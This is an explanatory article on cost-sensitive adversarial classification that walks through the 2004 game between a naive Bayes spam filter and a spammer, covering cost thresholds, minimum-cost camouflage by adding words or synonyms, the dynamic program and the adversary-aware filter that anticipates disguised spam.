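# Cost-sensitive adversarial classification: the spammer who weighs costs against gains

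## Spam filters, the cost of errors and the terms used here

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers under attack in machine learning. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and an attacker is anyone who alters inputs so that the program sorts them wrongly. The cost-sensitive version takes into account the attacker's cost for each alteration and gain from each success, and the fact that some errors cost the defender more than others. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) offered what they believed to be the first systematic treatment of the problem, as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Spam still made up 44.99% of email sent worldwide in 2025, according to *Spam and phishing in 2025* by the security company Kaspersky.

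A feature is a measured property of an input, such as whether the word "free" occurs in an email. Positive means malicious (here, spam) and negative means innocent. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that gets through.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up words

The filter in the 2004 game is a naive Bayes classifier, a method that Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already applied to junk mail. Training consists of counting. Given a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, the program works out how often each word occurs in either pile. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies is the word's log odds, which is above zero for words commoner in spam and below zero for words commoner in legitimate mail. For a new message x with features x₁, x₂ and so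 on, the filter starts from the log odds of spam in general and adds the log odds of each feature:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

The sum follows from Bayes' theorem if the features occur independently of one another within each class. The method is called naive because it makes this assumption. Without it, the program would need to estimate a probability for every combination of words, and no mailbox contains enough messages for that.

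*A Plan for Spam* (2002) gives word probabilities that the programmer Paul Graham calculated from his own mail, using about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. "Madam" has a spam probability of 0.99, "investment" 0.857 and "sorry" 0.082. Graham treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely at the start, so a probability p corresponds to log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives +4.60 for "madam", +1.79 for "investment" and −2.41 for "sorry". If only these three words count, the total is 3.97, and the message is e^3.97, or about 53, times more likely to be spam than legitimate. "Madam" never occurred in Graham's legitimate mail, so the raw counts would have made its log odds infinite, and Graham capped the probability of such words at 0.99.

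Words do not occur independently. "Nigeria" and "Lagos" tend to appear in the same fraudulent letter, so a filter counts much of the same evidence twice when it adds their log odds. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noted that naive Bayes estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1 for this kind of reason, although they tend to rank inputs in the right order. Elkan advised keeping the ranking and finding the cut-off by experiment.

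### How unequal errors move the threshold

Whether odds of 53 to 1 justify blocking a message depends on how bad each kind of error is. Graham thought that for most users, missing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. By that estimate, a filter that minimises the number of errors would block too much, because it would block any message that is more likely than not to be spam.

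The exact rule takes a few lines. Write U(a, b) for the value to the filter's owner of treating a message as class a when its true class is b. Blocking message x then has the expected value U(+,+)P(+|x) + U(+,−)P(−|x), and delivering it has the expected value U(−,+)P(+|x) + U(−,−)P(−|x). The filter should block when the first sum is larger. Collecting the terms in P(+|x) on one side and those in P(−|x) on the other gives

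P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U(−,−) − U(+,−)] / [U(+,+) − U(−,+)]

provided that a correct decision is always worth more than an error. The numerator is what the owner loses by getting a legitimate message wrong instead of right, and the denominator is the same loss for a spam message.

Dalvi and colleagues gave every correct decision a value of 1 and every missed spam a value of −1. They tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1000 for a false positive. The lowest penalty gives a threshold of (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, and the other thresholds are calculated the same way. The last column of the table shows the three-word message's gap at each threshold. The gap is a message's log odds minus the logarithm of the threshold, and a filter blocks messages with a positive gap.

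| Penalty for a false positive | Threshold (odds) | As a probability of spam | Log threshold | Gap of the three-word message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 84.6% | 1.70 | +2.27, blocked |
| 100 | 50.5 | 98.1% | 3.92 | +0.05, just blocked |
| 1000 | 500.5 | 99.8% | 6.22 | −2.24, delivered |

At the highest penalty the filter delivers a message that is 98% likely to be spam, and it is right to.

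These penalties are easy to confuse with a similar number in earlier work. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) assumed that a false positive costs λ times as much as a false negative and gave correct decisions no value. Their filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed λ. With the 2004 values, a penalty of λ gives a threshold of (1 + λ) / 2, so a penalty of 10 is equivalent to a λ of 5.5 in the earlier paper. Elkan showed that, with two classes, every reasonable table of costs reduces to one number, the threshold.

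A sensible λ depends on what happens to a blocked message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed 999 for a filter that deletes mail. They proposed 9 for one that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, or 1 if the recipient does not mind the sender's trouble. They tested all three values on Ling-Spam, a collection they had assembled from 2,412 messages to a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, which Dalvi and colleagues later used. With λ at 1 or 9, the filter was clearly better than none. At 999, a single false positive outweighed all 481 spam messages, and the filter beat having no filter only at one specific number of features. The team concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough for deleting mail.

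### Why filters decayed in use

An early filter by Sahami and colleagues, which used hand-made features as well as words, caught 98.3% of the junk in a test collection and blocked no legitimate mail. They then ran a similar filter on one user's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and blocked three legitimate ones, though none that the user would have missed much. The results differed partly because the test collections came from saved folders, from which people had already deleted many of the legitimate messages they only needed to read once.

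Tom Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, collected the further reasons in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), where "in vivo" means on a live account over time. One is that the share of spam varies. In one user's mail it ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. This share determines the first term of the log-odds sum, so it changes verdicts. The three-word message, which had 53-to-1 odds of being spam, would have odds of 25 to 1 on the day with 32% spam and 478 to 1 on the day with 90%. With a false-positive penalty of 100, the filter should deliver the message on the first of those days and block it on the second.

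The content of spam changes too. Fawcett tested an archive of spam from 2002 for sudden bursts of words. Some terms came and went all year ("free", "click"), one peaked with the season ("christmas"), and others belonged to a single campaign. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all burst in the same week. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of wanted Iraqi officials. It soon abated, and few of the words specific to it remained useful as evidence of spam.

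Fawcett treated the spammers' reaction to filters as a separate cause. Once filters searched for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or split words with formatting code that doesn't show when the message is displayed. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as a sign of spam. Against word-counting filters, spammers added ordinary English words to their messages. Attempts to evade filters have continued in other forms. Kaspersky describes several techniques for getting past security products, including emails from 2025 that carried malicious software inside a password-protected archive, with the password in a file alongside it.

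The playing-card campaign and the misspelling "v.ia.g.ra" both made an old filter worse. The campaign would have come and gone even if nobody had filtered email, but spammers would then have had no reason to misspell the drug's name. Dalvi and colleagues built their case on this difference. Learning methods for concept drift, the general name for data that change over time, allow the source of the data to change, but not in a way that depends on the classifier.

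In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the data that arrive after someone deploys a model with settings θ. These data depend on θ, whereas under ordinary drift they depend on the date. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses "performative drift" for change that a deployed model causes and "intrinsic drift" for the rest, and allows that one stream of data can have both, as email plainly does. Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory leaves out intrinsic drift, since it requires a model to produce the same data whenever someone deploys it.

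Recent evidence from malware detectors, not email filters, indicates that protecting a detector against one kind of change does not protect it against the other. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years of samples. Without countermeasures, a detection score for the whole period was 26.7, and attackers who knew the detector evaded it 99.9% of the time. Updating the detector with newly labelled samples raised the score to 49.0. Training it on simulated attacks cut evasion to 0.6%, but a simple combination of the two methods raised it to 19.4%. Only a scheme that renewed the attack training along with the updates kept both gains.

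### Terms from game theory

Game theory suits the problem because the data depend on the filter and the filter's designer can foresee this. To illustrate the terms, suppose that a filter has time to inspect only the text or only the pictures in each message, and that a spammer can put the sales pitch in either. The pitch gets through if the filter inspects the other.

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If a filter always inspects text, the spammer's best response is to use a picture instead.

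A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the example, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing side would switch. The equilibrium is for each side to toss its own coin for every message, so half the pitches get through.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The example is zero-sum if every pitch that passes is worth 1 to the spammer and −1 to the filter's owner. The 2004 game is not zero-sum, because a false positive hurts the owner without helping the spammer, and the owner gains nothing from the spammer's expense in altering a message.

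In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. A filter that commits to always inspecting text loses every time, but one that commits to the coin toss still stops half the pitches. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) compare deploying any model that changes its own data to a game of this kind. They distinguish a "stable" model, which is the best one for the data that results from its own deployment, from an "optimal" model, which performs best when every model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Repeated retraining can reach a stable model under suitable conditions, but it does not necessarily reach the optimal one, which is what a leader wants.

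### Norms and balls

Much of the later research on robust classifiers limits how far the attacker can change an input, measured with an Lp norm, instead of assigning a cost to each change. For example, suppose an email is represented by the counts of three words. If an attacker adds "meeting" three times, removes "free" four times and leaves the third word alone, the change is (3, −4, 0).

- The L0 norm counts the features that changed: 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it as it was.)
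- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given input. With ε = 4, the altered email lies inside the L0 and L∞ balls around the original and outside the L1 and L2 balls. With two features, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a disc and the L∞ ball a square. The L0 ball with ε = 1 is a cross of two infinite lines, since one feature may change by any amount while the other stays the same.

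The choice of norm matters a good deal for spam, where many features only record whether a word is present. For these features, the L0 and L1 norms both equal the number of words added or removed. The L∞ norm is useless because its ball contains only the original message when ε is below 1, and every possible message when ε = 1.

The 2004 model assigns a cost to each feature the spammer changes and a gain to a delivered message, and the spammer stops when the cost of the changes would exceed the gain. A norm ball only sets a boundary on the changes. Which of the costs that real attackers bear does a cost per changed feature capture? And is the norm ball a special case of the 2004 model, in which the cost of the changes exceeds the gain only beyond the boundary?

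## How the spammer decides what to change

The 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues has two players, Classifier (the filter together with its owner) and Adversary (the spammer). Each message x is spam with probability P(+) and legitimate with probability P(−), and its features follow the distribution for its class. The filter is a function C that assigns a class C(x) to every possible message. The spammer's strategy is a function A that turns a message x into the version that is sent, A(x). The filter receives A(x) rather than x, so it assigns the class C(A(x)).

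The spammer has no access to other people's mail, so A(x) = x for every legitimate message. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) kept this restriction when they revised the game in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, arguing that it holds in most security settings. The restriction excludes some attacks, such as those meant to make the filter block innocent messages, which Dalvi and colleagues mentioned but left to future work.

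### The payoffs

For the filter, V_i is the cost of measuring feature i, and U_C(a, b) is the owner's utility U(a, b), which sets the filter's threshold. For the spammer, W_i(x_i, x_i′) is the cost of changing feature i from x_i to x_i′, which is zero if nothing changes. The cost W(x, x′) of turning one whole message into another is the sum of these costs. U_A(a, b) is the value to the spammer when the filter treats a message of class b as class a. This value is positive for delivered spam, U_A(−,+), and typically negative for blocked spam, U_A(+,+). Legitimate mail is worth nothing to the spammer, whether or not the filter blocks it.

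Each player maximises an expected utility:

Filter: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i]

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The outer sums run over all messages x and both classes y. The inner sum in the filter's formula runs over the features the filter measures, which may differ between messages.

The cost of measuring features matters in some uses of classifiers but hardly at all in email. Dalvi and colleagues gave counter-terrorism as a case where collecting features takes many people and expensive equipment. A computer can read the words of an email at almost no cost, so their spam experiments left this part of the model untested. In general, the classifier's owner should measure a feature only if doing so raises expected utility by more than V_i, the cost of measuring it. Finding the best set of features could require trying every combination, so the team instead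 added features one at a time, a method known as greedy forward selection. The result gives the spammer a list of features worth changing, because altering a feature that the filter does not measure costs money and achieves nothing.

W prevents perfect imitation. If alterations were free, the spammer could copy a legitimate email word for word, and no filter could tell the two apart. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) explains that this is unlikely with real spam or fraud because a spam email identical to a legitimate one no longer carries the spammer's message. The 2004 paper likewise notes that such emails would stop selling the spammer's product. W therefore has to include lost sales as well as the effort of rewriting.

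### What the spammer knows

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium here. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists under a special cost model, but they considered it hopeless to calculate one in general. Even ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages, and a filter may block or deliver each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. The researchers also doubted that real opponents play optimally, as an equilibrium requires. In their version, the players take turns. The owner trains a filter on unaltered mail, the spammer works out the best response to it, and the owner then responds to the altered spam.

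The spammer's turn rests on two assumptions. First, both sides have complete information. The spammer knows the filter's measurement costs and utilities, which features it measures, and every probability it has learned from its training data, and the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and gains. Second, the spammer assumes the filter is an ordinary naive Bayes classifier, which classifies all mail as if no spammer had altered it.

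The spammer doesn't need complete information for this calculation. They need the log odds of each feature value, the threshold, and their own costs and gain, but not the owner's reasons for choosing that threshold. With this information, they can work out the filter's verdict on any draft before sending it. Still, few spammers would know even this much about a filter, and those who don't must guess or send test messages. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that full knowledge was unlikely in practice but thought that each side could make a rough guess at the other's parameters. Naveiro and colleagues called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic in security.

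### When a disguise is worth its cost

The spammer's expected utility has a separate term for each message, and changing one message affects only its own term, so the spammer can decide on each message separately. Legitimate mail contributes nothing to the utility. The spammer should leave a spam message unchanged if the filter would already deliver it, since any change would only add a cost.

Suppose that the filter would block x. Sending it unaltered pays U_A(+,+). Altering it without getting it past the filter pays U_A(+,+) minus the cost of the changes, which is worse. Altering it enough to get it delivered pays U_A(−,+) − W(x, x′), and among all the versions x′ that the filter lets through, the cheapest one pays most. Dalvi and colleagues called this version the minimum-cost camouflage of x, or MCC(x). It beats sending the message unaltered if

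U_A(−,+) − W(x, MCC(x)) > U_A(+,+)

With ΔU_A written for the gain U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+), the best response is

A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter blocks x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU_A

A(x) = x otherwise

The spammer's choice of changes depends only on the size of the costs relative to the gain. If every W_i and the gain were ten times as large, the spammer would send the same messages.

Suppose a message has a gap of 4 and the spammer can make any combination of three changes. Change A lowers the log odds by 3 at a cost of 2, B lowers them by 2 at a cost of 2, and C lowers them by 4 at a cost of 3. The filter blocks only messages with a positive gap, so reducing the gap to zero is enough. The table lists every combination, with the value of a blocked message set to zero.

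| Changes | Fall in log odds | Cost | Delivered? | Payoff if the gain is 3.5 | Payoff if the gain is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | No | −2 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | No | −2 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | Yes | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B and C | 6 | 5 | Yes | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| A and C | 7 | 5 | Yes | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| All three | 9 | 7 | Yes | −3.5 | −4.5 |

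The minimum-cost camouflage is C alone, at a cost of 3. With a gain of 3.5, the spammer makes this change and nets 0.5. With a gain of 2.5, the spammer sends the message unaltered, and the filter blocks it.

The model leaves out the option of not sending a message. This matters when a blocked message harms the spammer. Suppose the gain of 3.5 arises because a delivered message is worth 2.5 and a blocked one is worth −1. Making change C then leaves the spammer with 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. That is better than −1, so the spammer makes the change under the rule, but a real spammer would do better by sending nothing and ending with 0. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving a blocked message a value of zero.

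### Why finding the cheapest disguise is hard

A spammer with three possible changes can check all eight combinations by hand, but a message has 2ⁿ possible versions when each of n words may be present or absent. Naveiro and colleagues used a collection of emails described by only 54 words, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ versions.

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the search as an integer program, which is a minimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each feature i and each new value v that it could take, the variable δ_{i,v} is 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. ΔLO_{i,v} is the amount by which the change lowers the message's log odds. The program is:

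minimise Σ W_i(x_i, v) · δ_{i,v}

subject to Σ ΔLO_{i,v} · δ_{i,v} ≥ gap(x)

and Σ_v δ_{i,v} ≤ 1 for every feature i, with every δ_{i,v} equal to 0 or 1

The spammer minimises the total cost. The first constraint requires the changes to close the gap, and the second allows each feature at most one new value, since a word can't be replaced by two different words at once.

If each feature has only one possible new value, the spammer faces the problem that Chekuri and Quanrud (2018), in *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs*, call knapsack cover, which is to find the cheapest set of items whose total size reaches a required amount. The ordinary knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The spammer's problem takes this form if the spammer starts by making every useful change and then takes some back to save money. The changes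 taken back are the items in the bag, the money saved is their value, and the lost reduction in log odds is their weight. In the example, all three changes lower the log odds by 9 at a cost of 7. Only a reduction of 4 is necessary, so the spammer can give up 5. Taking back A and B gives up exactly 5 and saves 4, while taking back C gives up 4 and saves 3.

Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a spammer's problem in this way, so a fast method for the spammer would also be a fast method for knapsack. Knapsack is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a huge number of other problems.

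Starting with the change that lowers the log odds most per unit of cost is a short cut that can miss the best answer, because changes are indivisible. It does so in the example, where the ratios are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.33 for C. The spammer starts with A, which leaves a gap of 1. No small, low-cost change is available to close that gap, so the spammer must add B for a total cost of 4 or C for a total of 5.

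### The dynamic program

The knapsack problem has a standard way round this difficulty, and Dalvi and colleagues adapted it. They first rounded the log odds to multiples of a small step, so that the gap and the effect of each change become whole numbers. Their procedure, FindMCC(i, w), then finds the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by at least w steps using only the first i features. It relies on the fact that whatever the spammer does with feature i, the remaining features must close the rest of the gap as cheaply as possible:

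FindMCC(i, w) = the minimum over v of [W_i(x_i, v) + FindMCC(i − 1, w − ΔLO_{i,v})]

The possible values v include the current one, which changes nothing and has a cost of 0. The procedure skips values that would make the message look more like spam. If w is zero or less, the gap has closed and the remaining cost is 0. If w is still positive and no features are left, the cost is infinite because the spammer has failed.

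This table shows all the values for the example, with a step of 1.

| Changes available | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ∞ |
| A, B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the last column, the spammer must close a gap of 4, which A can't do alone. When B becomes available, skipping it still leaves the gap open. Making it costs 2 and leaves a gap of 2, which A closes for another 2, for a total of 4. When C becomes available, the spammer can skip it and keep the total of 4, or make it and close the whole gap at a cost of 3. The minimum cost is therefore 3. FindMCC also records the changes behind each cost, so it returns the altered message along with the minimum cost.

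The calculation is faster because each value is stored and never calculated twice. If W is the number of steps in the gap and |X_i| is the number of values that feature i can take, the work is at most proportional to W · Σ|X_i|. (This W is a whole number, unrelated to the cost function.) For a gap of 5, steps of 0.01 and 1,000 words that can each be present or absent, this gives 500 × 2,000, or a million operations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

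This is consistent with NP-hardness, because one more decimal place of precision adds only one digit to each number in the input but multiplies the running time by ten. Dalvi and colleagues therefore call the running time pseudo-linear. Rounding makes the result approximate, but smaller steps can make it as precise as needed. A careful spammer would round the effect of each change down and the gap up, to be certain that the filter lets the altered message through.

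*Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) studies the form of the problem in which a feature may have several possible new values. The items are divided into classes, and the solver must take exactly one from each. For the spammer, each class is a feature, and one of its items is to leave the feature alone. Before this paper, the standard dynamic program was essentially the only known algorithm of its type. Pawlewicz found one whose running time does not depend on the knapsack's capacity and is proportional to n + w⁴, where n is the number of items and w is the largest difference in weight within a class. In a variant for whole-number prices, the largest difference in price replaces w. If each change costs the spammer 1, that difference is 1, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of options, however large the gap.

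### Skipping hopeless messages

Some messages are so obviously spam that no affordable set of changes could rescue them, and a simple test finds many of these without running the dynamic program. Let r be the largest reduction in log odds per unit of cost that any single change offers. Closing the gap then costs at least gap(x) / r, even if the spammer could buy this best bargain in unlimited amounts. If that already exceeds the gain, the spammer should leave the message alone. This is Lemma 4.1 of the 2004 paper, which puts it as follows:

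if max (ΔLO_{i,v} / W_i(x_i, v)) < gap(x) / ΔU_A, then A(x) = x

In the example, r is 1.5, so closing the gap costs at least 4 / 1.5 = 2.67. If the gain is 2.5, the test shows that the message isn't worth altering, because the gain is below this minimum. If the gain is 2.8, the test can't rule out altering the message, so the spammer has to run the full program, which gives a minimum cost of 3. The message still isn't worth altering.

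The bound can be much further from the true value than this, because it treats changes as divisible. Chekuri and Quanrud give an example with two items and a requirement of B. One item covers all of B and costs 1, and the other covers B − 1 and is free. A buyer who must take whole items pays 1, while a buyer who can take fractions pays only 1/B, by combining the free item with 1/B of the other. Similarly, the lemma rules out very little when a spammer has one very low-cost change that almost closes the gap.

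If two new values for the same feature cost the same, the spammer can also drop the one that lowers the log odds less. Pawlewicz uses a stronger rule, removing any option if another in its class is at least as good and costs no more.

All of this depends on a filter that adds up log odds and on costs that add up feature by feature. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, gave a method that needs neither. They treat every possible version of an input as a point in a network, where each link is a single change with its own cost. The best disguise is the version that the attacker can reach at the lowest total cost among those the classifier accepts. Versions that could not exist, such as a malware program that no longer runs, have no links leading to them. The cost of a change can also depend on the attacker's earlier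 changes.

To find the cheapest path they used A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* continues from the version with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost to come. If the estimates are never too high, the first acceptable version it selects is the cheapest. The bound behind Lemma 4.1 is an estimate of this kind. In the example, change A costs 2 and leaves a gap of 1, for a total of 2 + 1/1.5 = 2.67. The totals for B and C are 3.33 and 3. The search explores A first and finds that continuing from there costs 4 or 5 in all. It then selects C, which already gets through, without examining any combination that starts with B.

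### Three ways to price a change

Dalvi and colleagues tested three sets of rules for what a spammer may change and what each change costs. In all three, a delivered spam message is worth 20 to the spammer and a blocked one 0, so the spammer gains 20 by getting a blocked message through.

| Scenario | Feature | Permitted change | Cost | Changes that a gain of 20 covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | Whether a given word is present | Add a missing word | 1 per word | 20 words |
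| Add length | Whether a given word is present | Add a missing word | 0.1 per character | 200 characters |
| Synonyms | The word at a given position | Replace it with a synonym | 1 per replacement | 20 replacements |

The last column gives the limits stated in the 2004 paper, which are slightly too high. The best response requires the cost to be less than the gain, and a spammer who adds 20 words for a gain of 20 ends up no better off than if the message were blocked. The spammer can therefore profit only by using at most 19 words, 199 characters or 19 replacements. In all three scenarios, any change that the rules forbid has in effect an infinite cost.

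Adding and substituting words are still standard attacks in research. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tests both on naive Bayes filters, along with attacks that disguise words or disrupt how a program splits text into words.

**Adding words.** In this scenario the spammer leaves the original text unchanged because it contains the sales pitch, and can only add words that are missing from it. Each added word costs 1, so the best ten to add are the ten that lower the log odds most. Greedy choice fails in general, but here the spammer can sort the missing words by their effect and add them from the top until the gap closes. *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (Van Melkebeek, 2025) derives this kind of rule from the dynamic program for knapsack, showing that if all items have the same value, packing the lightest first is optimal. For a spammer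 who starts with every word added and takes some back, the lightest items are the words that help least.

The spammer should first add the words that most lower the message's total log odds. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that the spammer adds words in decreasing order of log odds, which would put the most spam-like words first. They evidently meant increasing order, since they later describe the added words as having very low, negative log odds. Even increasing order is not quite right, because their filter also counts a word's absence as evidence. Suppose that one word occurs in 10% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail, and another in 0.1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. When present, the rarer word has the lower log odds, −3.00 against −2.20. But the common word's absence was adding 2.20 to the message's total, and the rare word's only 0.02. Adding the common word therefore lowers the total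 by 4.39 and adding the rare one by 3.02, so the common word should go first.

A gain of 20 is generous under these rules. If each added word lowers the log odds by 3, nineteen words close a gap of 57, which means the message's odds of being spam started at e⁵⁷ (a 25-digit number) times the threshold. This helps explain why every spam message in the Ling-Spam collection got past the ordinary filter this way in the experiments.

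**Adding length.** Dalvi and colleagues justified a price per character with a hypothetical spammer who pays for each bit sent. The allowance of 200 characters is enough for 40 five-letter words, twice as many as in the first scenario, so this spammer will look for short words that are typical of legitimate mail. Greedy choice can fail here because words differ in price. Suppose the changes A, B and C from the example are words of four, four and six letters, at costs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. C alone then closes the gap and costs less than A and B together, although A has the best ratio. The spammer therefore needs the dynamic program. Working out the best response took about 500 milliseconds per email in this scenario and less than 5 in the other two. The slow cases were emails with log odds above 50, where the table has many columns.

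**Replacing words with synonyms.** Here the spammer rewrites the text itself while trying to keep its meaning. The team took the synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The earlier message with the words "madam", "investment" and "sorry" had a gap of 2.27 when the false-positive penalty was 10. Replacing "investment" with a neutral synonym, one with log odds of zero, would lower the total by 1.79 and leave the message blocked. Replacing "madam" with one would lower it by 4.60 and get the message delivered at a cost of 1.

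Each position in the text is a separate feature in this scenario, so a spammer who has written "madam" three times must make three replacements to remove it, and each one adds to the cost. Greedy choice works again because all replacements cost the same: the spammer picks the best synonym for each position and starts with the position where it helps most. In a short message, the spammer can run out of useful replacements long before reaching the allowance of 20, because most words have few synonyms and some of those are just as typical of spam as the original.

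## How the filter can anticipate the spammer

Anyone who knows the costs, the gain and the filter can work out what a spammer who follows the best-response rule would do with any message. They can also work backwards from an email that has arrived to the messages it may have started as. Dalvi and colleagues used this to build an adversary-aware filter. It still contains the ordinary naive Bayes filter, because the spammer thinks that filter is in use and designs every disguise to get past it.

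### The one probability that changes

For each incoming message x′, the aware filter picks the class with the higher expected value, as the ordinary filter does. The spammer does not alter the share of spam in the mail or change legitimate messages, so P(+), P(−) and P(x′|−) stay the same. The spammer changes only the probability of seeing x′ given that a message is spam, and Dalvi and colleagues write its new value as P_A(x′|+).

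Spam can arrive as x′ in two ways. Either the spammer wrote something else, for which x′ was the best response, or the spammer wrote x′ and left it alone. The new probability adds up both:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+) + I(x′) · P(x′|+)

The sum runs over the origins of x′, which are all the messages, other than x′ itself, that the spammer would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unaltered and 0 if not. All the probabilities on the right-hand side come from the original training data, which Dalvi and colleagues assume to contain no disguised spam.

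| Ordinary filter's verdict on x′ | Cost of the cheapest disguise | Probability of x′ under spam | Aware filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | None needed | Rises if x′ has origins | Block if it rises enough |
| Block | Less than the gain | Falls to zero | Deliver |
| Block | The gain or more | Unchanged | Block |

If the ordinary filter would block a message that the spammer could have disguised at a profit, a spammer who follows the rule would never send it undisguised. The aware filter therefore delivers that message, no matter how much it reads like spam.

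One line of the filter algorithm in the 2004 paper contains a misprint. It calculates the value of blocking a message using U_C(−,+), the utility of delivering spam, but the paper's general formula requires U_C(+,−), the utility of blocking legitimate mail. With the utilities used in the experiments, a filter programmed from the uncorrected line would apply no penalty for false positives and would block any message more likely than not to be spam.

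### Narrowing down the origins

The sum over possible original emails is hard to compute. If spammers can only add words, any word in an email may have been added, so an email with 200 different words has 2²⁰⁰ − 1 possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues proved results that usually leave very few of these to consider.

Suppose the three words in the table are a filter's strongest signs of legitimate mail. As in the word-adding scenario, each added word costs 1 and the gain is 20.

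| Word | Share of spam that contains it | Share of legitimate mail | Fall in log odds when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntax | 1% | 23% | 3.4 |
| corpus | 1% | 20% | 3.2 |
| dialect | 1% | 17% | 3.0 |

A spam message has a gap of 5 and contains none of these words. The spammer adds "syntax", which reduces the gap to 1.6, and then "corpus", which reduces it to −1.6, so the ordinary filter would deliver the altered message.

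**Every change must have been necessary.** If the spammer could undo one change and still get the message delivered, they would have saved money by never making it. This is Lemma 5.1 of the 2004 paper. If x′ is the cheapest disguise of x, then for every feature i that differs between them,

gap(x′) + LO(x_i) − LO(x′_i) > 0

where LO is the log odds of a feature value. In the example, a word can be an addition only if removing it raises the log odds by more than 1.6. "Syntax" and "corpus" pass this test. A word such as "with", whose removal might raise them by 0.2, fails it and must have been in the original.

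The lemma also implies that the aware filter still delivers most legitimate mail. A genuine message from a linguist might have a gap of −40. No single word accounts for 40, so the message has no origins and the aware filter delivers it. The aware filter is stricter than the ordinary one only in a band just below the threshold, no wider than the effect of the strongest word in the message.

If x′ is the cheapest disguise of x and some of the necessary changes have already been made at no cost to the spammer, then by Theorem 5.2 the spammer's cheapest way to finish is to make the remaining changes and arrive at x′. If finishing at some other message x″ were cheaper, a spammer starting from x could pay for the first changes, continue to x″ and spend less in total than x′ costs. Going straight from x to x″ costs no more than this detour, so x″ would be a cheaper disguise than x′, which contradicts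 the assumption that x′ is the cheapest.

The proof needs the triangle inequality, which means that a direct change costs no more than a detour, because the route to x″ may change the same feature twice. Dalvi and colleagues therefore assume that the cost of changing a feature is what they call a semi-metric. Every change costs something, leaving a feature alone costs nothing, and W_i(a, c) ≤ W_i(a, b) + W_i(b, c) for any three values. Changing a to b may cost a different amount from changing b to a. They argue that the inequality holds in most real domains, since anyone who wants to change a to c can go through b.

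They also described the costs in all three of their scenarios as metrics, which is doubtful for synonyms. "Automobile" is a synonym of "car", and "car" is a synonym of "railcar", but "automobile" is not a synonym of "railcar". If the rules allow a word to be replaced only by its own listed synonyms, changing "automobile" to "railcar" through "car" costs 2, but the direct change is impossible. This violates the triangle inequality, which every metric must satisfy. Some costs that real attackers face violate it too.

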